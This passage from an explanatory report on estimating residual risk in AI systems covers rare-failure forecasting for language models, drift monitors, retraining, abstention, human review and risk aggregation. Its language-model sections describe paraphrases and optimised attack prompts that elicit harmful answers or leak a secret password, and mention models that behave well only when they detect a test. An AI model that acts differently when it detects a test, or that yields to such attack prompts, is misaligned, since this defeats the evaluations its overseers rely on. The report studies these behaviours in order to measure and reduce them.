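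Their article is a roadmap and does not report a completed proof for any machine. The hardest part is the environment error. The argument assumes that situations follow some probability distribution and that engineers can limit how far the simulator's distribution departs from it. He and colleagues acknowledge that these distributions are irregular, have many dimensions and are hard to compare.

Suppose the limit is 10 crashes per billion kilometres. The simulated rate is 2, the sampling error is at most 3, the system error is at most 1, and the engineers put the environment error at no more than 3. The total is 9, so the car passes. But if the simulator leaves out a situation that arises 20 times per billion kilometres and always ends in a crash, the true environment error is about 20, and the car's crash rate is more than twice the limit. The theorem is still correct, but the engineers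 entered a wrong number because they did not know about the situation.

The approach is more convincing where engineers can easily sample the real environment. He and colleagues mention a limit of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. A warehouse could test that limit directly with 30,000 items. The limit for aircraft is one failure per billion flight hours, so most of the argument would have to rest on the simulator.

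### Forecasting a language model's worst response

A language model can answer the same question safely a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one.

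Each request therefore has its own probability of a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the most dangerous request in a much larger set. They convert each probability *p* into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory suggests that among the highest scores this share follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

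ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One request in *n* should then score above −(ln n + b) / a. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln p by a third.

| Number of requests | Probability of harm from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
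| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, the harmful behaviour was producing one specific sentence about making a dangerous substance, because software can calculate the probability of a given sentence without generating thousands of answers. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

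They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a set of up to 500,000 requests. This chance can be high even when each request carries only a small risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

All these tests assumed that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating across six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues are therefore optimistic when they suggest that billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation.

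### Cheaper estimates and what they refer to

Repeated sampling takes many answers to estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful one. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's probability of a harmful answer is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters and assumes that another AI model correctly identifies which answers are harmful.

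Their results also show that the probability of a harmful answer to one request is a poor guide to the probability for similar requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in 8 million. An ordinary paraphrase, not intended to trick the model, raised it to 28 per cent.

Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of their reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were accurate. This test was easy because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. They also divided the reworded requests at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both sets.

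Other researchers estimate how often a random input will cause a particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of a small model and checked its estimates against more than 4 billion runs. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output, was the most accurate. A second method fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates, so it doesn't need to find an input that causes the output. It was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. The output was always one token (a word or part of one), and the input tokens were chosen independently at random, so the tests were far from real conversations.

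When importance sampling finds no input that causes the output, it returns an estimate of zero, which could be badly misleading in a safety report. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by dividing a rare event into stages, each more extreme than the last. A probability of one in 100 million becomes eight stages of one in ten. At each stage, software keeps the most extreme tenth of the cases and generates new ones like them. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid missing a catastrophe might reasonably choose the older method, even though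 it is less accurate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to models whose internal workings they can't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for prompts that make a model produce excessively long answers, and could estimate the probability of such an answer from as few as 200 prompts. Their software creates prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, so the estimate applies only to that kind of prompt. They warn that it does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It is useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

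### When the test lacks a rare kind of request

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on chatbot users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. They tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

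They separate the forecast's error by source. Chance affects which high scores appear in the test, and with the usual settings this tends to make the forecast too high. The true relationship may also be curved rather than straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of request, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast will be too low.

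They illustrated the last problem with an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecasting formula can solve this if the scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks.

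Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself, training it on many sets of prompts so that its worst responses fall closer to the forecast line. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. Gentler training on the toxic prompts cut the error by a factor of about 3. But they tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so the results do not show that a forecast would become reliable for an attack nobody has invented yet.

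### Failures that nobody has listed

For a known kind of rare failure, engineers can often find something to measure. They can put objects on a test track, count near misses or ask a model the same dangerous question 10,000 times. They can't do any of this for a failure that nobody has described, because they don't know what to test or count.

Failure counts from normal use, such as Waymo's crash record, include failures from causes that engineers didn't list, so field testing remains necessary even when they have good methods for every hazard on their list. But the distance driven limits how low a failure rate these counts can support.

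Engineers can also estimate how much their list leaves out. Betschinske and colleagues describe research on the chance that a type of scenario has not yet appeared in a set of driving data. If a type occurs on average once per 100 million kilometres, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30 million kilometres of recordings will not contain it, and a 5 per cent chance that 300 million will not. They warn that even unlimited data may not cover every type if it is collected inadequately, for example if test cars never drive at night.

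The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will occur. If a company has recorded 10,000 incidents, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, about 30/10,000 or 0.3 per cent of future incidents will be of a kind it has never seen. At 1,000 incidents a year, that is about three. This gives a probability for unlisted failures as a group, which the company can check by counting how many new kinds turn up the next year. The estimate doesn't measure how severe those failures will be, and it requires people to recognise new kinds of incident.

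A team that deliberately tries to make a system fail may discover a hazard that no record contains, and engineers can then estimate its frequency by the usual methods. A long search by people with varied experience that finds nothing new is mildly reassuring, but it does not give a rate. Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on inputs drawn from a very wide distribution, which gives at least a small probability to anything the model might meet in use. One purpose would be to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such testing could reveal a dangerous response, but the response's frequency among the test inputs would not show how often it occurs in use.

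Drift can undermine all these estimates. Suppose households near the utility's lines start installing a new type of battery charger that hides the electrical signal of a fallen line. Ten years of earlier fault records would not show the problem, so both the count of past failures and the Good–Turing estimate would be too low.

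## How much risk do safeguards remove?

A hospital can prove to an auditor that it has safeguards such as a drift monitor, a retraining schedule and a doctor who checks the model's predictions. To estimate the residual risk, it also needs to know how many harms each safeguard prevents and whether the safeguard causes any. Researchers have tested several responses to drift, but they have nearly always measured the effect on accuracy or forecasts rather than on harm.

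### An illustration: 32 harms a year instead of 109

A hypothetical system makes 1,000 decisions a day. Twice a year, a harmful drift raises its error rate from 3 to 6 per cent, which adds 30 errors a day. One error in 100 harms somebody, so each day of drift causes 0.3 extra harms on average. If nobody responds and each drift lasts 182 days, the two drifts cause 2 × 182 × 0.3, or about 109 extra harms a year.

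Now the operator adds a monitor that catches 80 per cent of drifts. Detecting and repairing each of these takes 21 days, while a missed drift still lasts 182. The average duration is

0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 182 = 16.8 + 36.4 = 53.2 days

and the residual harm is 2 × 53.2 × 0.3, or about 32 harms a year. Missed drifts cause about 22 of these, or roughly two thirds. The operator would therefore gain more from catching more drifts than from repairing them faster.

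| Arrangement | Harms from drift per year |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 109 |
| Catches 80%, repaired in 21 days | 32 |
| Catches 80%, repaired in 10 days | 27 |
| Catches 90%, repaired in 21 days | 22 |
| Catches 80% in 21 days, and an audit ends every missed drift after 91 days | 21 |

The catch rate is usually the least certain number in such a calculation. If it comes from a monitor that caught eight of ten past drifts, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, and the residual could be from 15 to 66 harms a year. Repairs can also fail. If one in ten has no effect, only 72 per cent of drifts end early, and the residual rises from 32 to about 40 harms a year.

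None of these arrangements affects the system's ordinary errors. An ordinary error rate of 3 per cent causes another 110 harms a year, so even a perfect drift monitor would remove only about half of all harms.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining a model means fitting it again to recent cases with known outcomes. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to test how often a model should be retrained. When a child arrives, their model estimates the probability that the child will need a bed, and the sum of these probabilities is the forecast of beds needed that day. They replayed five years of visits with retraining schedules from weekly to every three years, and once without any retraining.

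In 2024, the model's forecast was off by an average of 10.6 beds a day without retraining, compared with 1.79 with weekly retraining. The hospital admits about 38 children a day. Over the five years, the average error was 7.7 beds without retraining, 4.1 with yearly retraining, 2.7 with monthly and 2.6 with weekly. Monthly retraining therefore gave most of the benefit of weekly retraining with about a quarter of the computing.

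The model without retraining still ranked patients fairly well. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home, fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. But the admission probabilities it predicted had become too low, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed most of the deterioration. The setting also favoured retraining, because the hospital soon knows which children it admitted. Williams and colleagues did not measure whether better forecasts shortened delays or prevented harm.

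Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that retraining on a drift alarm often works worse than retraining on a schedule, even though a schedule isn't timed to the drift. In one set of simulations, a simple model processed 10,000 cases. The correct answers changed halfway through, and the model could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the change.

| When the model retrains | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Drift that comes and goes |
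|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The threshold method used up between 66 and 77 per cent of its retrainings before the drift, in response to chance variation. The statistical test, by contrast, often failed to react to gradual drift. Under sudden drift, slow retraining raised the threshold method's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, because the delay prevented some of the premature retrainings. But if each retraining takes 520 steps and one is scheduled every 500, the system skips every second one.

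Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, reached the opposite conclusion using records of 143,049 patients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Updating their mortality model when the inputs shifted worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged during the Covid-19 pandemic. The gain they report over the unchanged model looks too large to be right, so only its direction is useful. They also tuned the alarm threshold and the amount of recent data, which may explain part of the advantage. The two studies used different alarms, and Dasari's strict limit on retraining meant that each false alarm wasted one of the few updates allowed. An operator who can retrain easily could combine a schedule with alarms.

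Retraining brings its own risks. Subasri and colleagues found that longer training during updates made the model forget older patterns and overfit recent ones. They also warn that a model may learn from outcomes it has influenced.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the operator can recalibrate it, which means correcting the probabilities without changing the rest of the model. The simplest correction adds one number, *b*, to the logarithm of the odds:

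ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

With *b* = −0.5, a probability of 10 per cent falls to about 6 per cent, and a probability of 40 per cent falls to about 29 per cent. The order of the cases stays the same.

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) compares this with refitting the whole model. The score uses 14 survey answers to estimate the probability that an American school student attempted suicide in the past year. Ma, Jia and Zhang built it on the 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

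With only 250 new answers, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and the one-number correction worked better in all 50 repetitions. But even with 1,000 new answers, the correction met the researchers' standard for accurate probabilities in only 76 to 88 per cent of repetitions. With 2,000, it did so in 92 to 100 per cent.

Sometimes a model's probabilities can be corrected without collecting new outcomes. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) reports that a correction using only the known frequency of each condition in the training data reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 25.1 to 1.4 percentage points across 12 outputs. This kind of correction can work when the probabilities are all too high or all too low for a known reason, but it can't reveal a new relation between the heart's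 electrical signals and disease.

Frequent recalibration can make decisions less stable. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) describes a loan model that was recalibrated every year using the previous year's outcomes. The model's average calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.026, but the paper's measure of year-to-year change in performance rose from 0.032 to 0.042. This is weak evidence, because the study had only nine years of data and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The effect is plausible, though, because each correction is a year late and moves the probabilities the wrong way if the pattern has since reversed.

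### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without correct answers. One common method starts with two identical copies, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels each new batch of cases, the student learns from those labels, and the software then moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

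Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested adaptation on photographs with severe noise, blur and other disturbances. Without adaptation, the model classified 18.0 per cent of them correctly. One version of the method raised this to 27.3 per cent on the standard sequence of disturbances. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, average accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent, less than half the accuracy without adaptation.

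The cause is a feedback loop in which the student learns from some wrong labels produced by the teacher, the student's mistakes pass back to the teacher, and the teacher produces worse labels for the next batch. When Sójka and colleagues kept the teacher's learned parameters fixed, accuracy on the long sequence was 31.3 per cent. An operator who ran only the standard test would have installed a safeguard that eventually does more harm than having no safeguard.

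Adaptation can also reduce accuracy when conditions have barely changed. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested three methods on small images under 75 conditions. All three raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, but each lowered it in six or seven conditions, mostly mild ones in which the original model was already at least 90 per cent accurate.

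That average gives every condition equal weight, but mild conditions may be far more common in use. Suppose adaptation lowers accuracy by one percentage point in clear weather and raises it by 20 in fog. If the weather is clear 96 per cent of the time and foggy 4 per cent, accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points on average (−0.96 + 0.80). Adaptation might still reduce risk if errors in fog are more dangerous than errors in clear weather.

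Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, regard adaptation as a temporary solution, because the model may eventually perform so badly that the operator has to take it offline and retrain it. They propose running a risk monitor alongside adaptation to detect when this happens.

### Leaving some cases unanswered

A system that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and usually passes the case to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases such a system answers, and selective risk as its error rate on those cases.

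Suppose the invented system makes 60 errors in 1,000 decisions after a drift. It is then set to abstain on the 200 cases where it is least confident, which contain 40 of the errors. It still decides 800 cases, a coverage of 80 per cent, and gets 20 of them wrong, a selective risk of 2.5 per cent. That looks better than its error rate before the drift. But if the people who take over the other 200 cases get 10 per cent of them wrong, they add 20 errors. The total falls from 60 to 40, a reduction of a third, although the system's own error rate has fallen by more than half.

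Changing the abstention threshold can be a quicker response to drift than retraining. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used 60 streams of cases for each kind of drift and found that a retraining loop "reacts late and little" when drift makes the model worse. The methods that did best under such drift changed only the abstention threshold.

Abstention fails if the model is confidently wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which a network answered only 60 per cent of images, and its top five guesses included the correct label for 98 per cent of those. It also warns that a threshold that works smoothly in ordinary tests may not respond properly when the evidence for an answer is missing.

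### Intervals that widen after mistakes

For a model that predicts a quantity, conformal prediction adds a range intended to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. In a simple version, software finds the margin that 90 per cent of the model's errors on past cases fall within, then adds it on both sides of each new prediction. This works if new cases resemble the old ones. In *SteelAgent* (2026), intervals for the strength of steel contained the true value only about 38 per cent of the time on data from a source left out of development, 52.4 percentage points short of their 90 per cent target.

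Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the intervals as true values arrive. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual rule:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate the software currently aims for, and γ sets how fast it reacts. The term err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.082, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss.

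*Green SARC* (2026) tested the effect of data drift on a system that controls the cost of AI agents. The system used short conversations to set its limits, then applied them to long ones. Fixed limits covered 98.8 per cent of cases instead of the target of 90, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. Adaptive limits brought coverage back to 90.0 per cent.

The guarantee covers the long-run average, so it allows bad periods. If intervals contain the true value 50 per cent of the time for 10 days and 94.4 per cent for the next 90, the average is still 90 per cent. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that existing adaptive methods struggled after a sudden change, and proposed a faster one. All of these methods need the true values, which may arrive late. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering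 regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that very wide intervals are of little use for decisions. The system therefore also needs a way to abstain, and intervals reduce harm only if somebody acts differently when they are wide.

### Fallbacks and human review

A fallback replaces the model with something simpler, such as a fixed rule or the procedure staff used before. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert system that had to go offline during the Covid-19 pandemic because the patient population changed. The paper doesn't report how many sepsis cases staff missed with or without the alerts, so it doesn't show how much risk switching the system off removed.

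Whether a fallback helps depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose the invented operator replaces a drifting model with a fixed rule during the 7 days it takes to repair the model. The rule has a 5 per cent error rate and the drifting model 6 per cent, so the switch avoids 10 errors a day. The monitor catches 1.6 drifts a year on average, so the fallback prevents about 1.1 harms a year. But a false alarm that replaces a healthy model with the rule for 7 days adds 20 errors a day, which causes 1.4 harms over the week. One false alarm a year would more than cancel the benefit. A fallback is more valuable when drift can make the model much worse than the rule.

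Human review is a common safeguard, but organisations often describe it without measuring it. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, did not test how often the grid operator recognises a false alarm. The important measures are the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct and the share of its correct decisions that they change to wrong ones.

Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 decisions an AI system makes each day, correct 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct decisions. If drift raises the number of errors to 60 a day, the reviewers reduce it to about 43. On a normal day with 30 errors, they correct 18 but introduce about 19, so the total rises slightly, to about 31. An organisation can measure how often reviewers correct errors and how often they introduce them by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work.

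### Advance permission to change a medical device

Retraining the model in a medical device may require a new application to the regulator, because the new model is no longer the one the regulator assessed. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to the FDA for permission to sell a device. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept such plans. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

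For the hospital mortality model, a plan might allow retraining on the latest year of records if the new version stays within fixed error limits for each age group. Adding a new blood test as an input, or using the model for children, would need a separate application unless the plan covered that change.

The benefit comes partly from faster repairs. If every repair in the invented system needed its own review and took 90 days instead of 21, drift would cause about 65 harms a year instead of 32. The risk is that a bad update passes the tests. Frequent retraining makes this more likely because each update is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. A protocol also has to prevent updates that improve a model's performance on new patients but worsen it on others. *SHIFT-JEV* aims to do this by accepting an update only if it improves accuracy in the new conditions without reducing it in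 earlier ones.

Subasri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that regulation does not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change, but they cite a 2021 article that predates both the law and the guidance. Their concern still applies to a model that adapts with every batch, because the manufacturer has no obvious moment to test each new version before patients depend on it.

### Measures and safeguards for other hazards

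The table covers seven hazards other than drift. Several of the measures build on those proposed by Schnitzer and colleagues.

| Hazard | Best available measure | Best safeguard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Share of wrong labels in a random sample that experts label again | Clear labelling rules, independent checks, and software that finds suspicious labels | How much the remaining errors raise the failure rate in use |
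| Poor coverage | Failure rate in each condition, with its uncertainty and how often the condition occurs | More data from neglected conditions, or no use in them | Conditions that nobody has listed |
| Lack of robustness | Rise in errors at realistic levels of disturbance | Training on disturbed cases, or a second method with different weaknesses | How often disturbances occur, alone and together |
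| Miscalibration | Gap between predicted and observed frequencies, by risk level and group | Recalibration on recent outcomes | Which decisions the wrong probabilities change, and with what harm |
| Bias | Misses and false alarms for each group | Better data for the affected group, then a new test | Data on group membership, and agreement on which differences are unacceptable |
| Opacity | Share of the system's errors that users notice, with and without an explanation | Explanations that have passed such a test | Evidence from real work rather than short experiments |
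| Poor design choices | Comparison with a simpler design on fresh data | Independent review of the reasons before development | How many failures the review prevents |

An operator can sometimes use a before-and-after test to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes. Suppose the utility corrects its labels, retrains the grid classifier and finds that the miss rate falls from 10 to 9 per cent. In the invented district with 40 faults a year, that prevents 0.4 missed faults a year. Patrols would have found half of these anyway, and one in 200 of the rest would have started a serious fire, so the correction prevents 0.001 serious fires a year. The residual risk was 0.01 serious fires a year, so the correction removes a tenth of it, a reduction the utility could not have calculated from the share of labels corrected.

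The measures in the table assess only part of the problem of opacity and poor design choices. Users may notice more errors because an explanation has made them suspicious of every answer, so the test should also count the correct answers they reject. Comparing a complicated design with a simpler one can show that the complexity was unnecessary, but not that both design teams overlooked the same danger.

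### When one safeguard weakens another

Other remedies besides robustness training also have side effects. Subasri and colleagues found that adding diagnosis codes improved their model overall but widened the gaps in performance between groups of diagnoses. When they fine-tuned a model on more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals got worse. A hospital group that looked only at average performance could approve both changes without noticing the wider gaps or the decline at academic hospitals.

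Protecting privacy can make bias harder to find. Ma and colleagues left sex, race, ethnicity and sexual identity out of their suicide-risk score, partly to avoid using sensitive attributes. They acknowledge that this prevents checks of whether the score's probabilities are accurate for each of these groups. An organisation could keep such data out of the model and store it separately for audits, but it would then have to protect it.

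One safeguard can also hide the signals that another needs. In Dasari's simulations, a model that learned a little from every new answer kept its accuracy at about 77 per cent after the drift, whatever the retraining policy. Its errors were so stable that the statistical drift test triggered only about one retraining per run. That was harmless here because the small updates were working, but they could delay a useful warning if an operator relies on retraining alarms to learn that the world has changed.

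Abstention and human review draw on the same people's time. If a reviewer has eight hours for 50 difficult cases, each gets almost ten minutes. If drift causes the system to send 200, each gets less than two and a half, and the cases are probably harder. An error rate measured in a calm month would then underestimate the reviewer's mistakes. To measure the safeguards' combined effect, the operator should test them together under a realistic workload, then switch them off one at a time on recorded cases.

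### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the hypothetical operator adds a regular expert audit to the monitor. The monitor misses 20 per cent of drifts, and the audit alone misses 25 per cent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss 5 per cent. If the operator repairs the remaining 95 per cent in 21 days, the residual risk falls from 32 to about 17 harms a year.

As with the grid's two protection devices, multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

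P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(audit misses, given that the monitor missed)

The monitor and the audit may both rely on the same hospital records, in which a new illness doesn't show up. If the monitor misses 20 per cent of drifts and the audit misses 75 per cent of those, then 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.75) get past both. The residual risk is then about 27 harms a year.

| What the audit does | Both miss | Harms from drift per year |
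|---|---|---|
| There is no audit | – | 32 |
| It fails independently of the monitor | 5% | 17 |
| It misses 75% of what the monitor misses | 15% | 27 |
| It catches nothing that the monitor misses | 20% | 32 |

The audit's miss rate is 25 per cent in all three cases, so testing the audit by itself would not show whether it prevents about 15 harms a year, 5 or none. A safeguard with a worse miss rate could be more valuable if it used different evidence. For example, doctors who examine a small random sample of patients afresh might detect the new illness even though the records do not show it.

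Safeguards that share evidence are especially risky when a model adapts to its own predictions and a monitor uses the same predictions to judge whether the adaptation is working. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines such a design, in which a statistical test on the model's output controls the adaptation. If the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, both the adaptation and the test can go wrong. Abstention based on the model's confidence would fail at the same time, so the three safeguards together might provide little more protection than one.

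An operator can look for this dependence by replaying old drifts, or creating artificial ones, and recording which safeguards miss each one. In 100 trials, independent safeguards with these miss rates would both miss about 5 drifts, compared with 15 in the example of shared records, a difference large enough to detect. The trials have to include changes that both safeguards could miss, such as an illness that leaves the usual records looking normal. If every artificial drift visibly changes the inputs, the safeguards may appear independent until a drift occurs that neither detects.

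## Can the numbers be combined into one judgement of acceptable risk?

An organisation can combine its estimates into one figure if it counts each harm once, measures all harms in the same unit, and states which people and what period the figure covers. Harms to rights such as privacy or free expression are hard to include because people can often rank them but cannot easily add them up. To judge whether the total risk is acceptable, somebody also has to choose a limit. Engineers have several principles for choosing one, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

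### One in a million, or almost certain

Suppose an AI service has 10,000 users, each of whom uses it 1,000 times a year, and every interaction has a one in a million chance of seriously harming the user. That makes ten million interactions and an expected ten harms a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

where *p* is one in a million and *n* is ten million.

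| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A particular user suffers harm during the year | 0.1% |
| At least one user suffers harm during the year | 99.995% |

A company could truthfully claim to have kept a promise to hold "the probability of harm" below 1 per cent even if it was almost certain to harm somebody.

The expected number also doesn't show how the harms are spread over time. Suppose all the harm comes from a faulty software update that happens in one year out of 100 and harms 1,000 users at once. The expected number is still ten a year, and each user's annual risk is still 0.1 per cent, but local hospitals could treat ten extra patients a year more easily than 1,000 in one day.

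Small harms can accumulate in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where one post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, and most posts not at all, but many posts together may cause serious harm.

### What a test without any harm shows

The EU AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of probability and severity, but Gasiola and colleagues show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable meanings. Providers have a motive to pick the meanings that put their systems in a lower risk class, because higher classes face more obligations. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking".

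For a system that a provider has tested without seeing any harm, the table gives three estimates of the probability of harm per use. The middle one is a Bayesian estimate that starts from a flat prior.

| Tests, all harmless | Observed rate | Average with a flat prior | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

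A provider that reports only the observed rate gets the best result by testing as little as possible. Gasiola and colleagues attribute this approach to frequentists. That is a little unfair, because frequentists would normally report the upper limit as well.

They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would make it easier to spot an interpretation chosen for convenience, but a pass-or-fail decision still needs one rule. The upper limit is the best candidate for serious harms, because missing evidence then counts against the provider. But using it would be expensive for small companies, which Gasiola and colleagues say can least afford extensive measurement.

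### Harms without a common unit

An assessor needs a common unit, usually money, to add a burnt house to a broken leg. Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission's impact assessment for the Act found that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Some of these harms leave no visible trace. For example, a person whose private messages leak may lose no money but may stop writing frankly to friends. The same leak may also be trivial for one person but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

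A deeper objection is that rights limit what companies and authorities may do to people. On this view, a company cannot make a violation acceptable by showing that its customers gain more than the victims lose.

Courts do sometimes attach sums to such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The €400 compensates that person, but it doesn't entitle the Commission to repeat the transfer for the same sum. Multiplying it by a million people would give the total damages, but it would be odd to treat that total as a measure of how much privacy had been lost.

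Gasiola and colleagues reply that assessors can rank harms without pricing them. A court ranks one interest above another whenever it decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Researchers could use many such decisions to work out how seriously courts take different interferences. The Act's list of high-risk uses also reflects a political ranking.

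This reply refutes the claim that nobody can compare harms to rights, but a ranking is not enough to calculate a total. Suppose an assessor ranks a delayed benefit payment as level 1, a disclosed medical record as level 2 and a wrongful arrest as level 3. Each year, system A causes one wrongful arrest and system B causes 20 delayed payments.

| Points for levels 1, 2 and 3 | System A | System B | Worse system |
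|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 20 | B |
| 1, 10, 100 | 100 | 20 | A |

Both sets of points respect the ranking. Gasiola and colleagues suggest adding a coarse scale to the ranking, and some of the scales they cite rise geometrically, like the one in the bottom row. Whoever chooses the scale's steps decides how many delayed payments equal an arrest. An assessor who does not want to make that decision can set a separate limit for each kind of harm and report the results side by side.

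### Average harm or worst harm

Where harms do have a common unit, the simplest way to combine probability and severity is to calculate the expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E), summed over all harmful events *E*

where P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) its severity. In the invented cases below, severity is the number of people seriously harmed if the event happens.

| System | Chance of the event in a year | People harmed if it happens | Expected number harmed per year |
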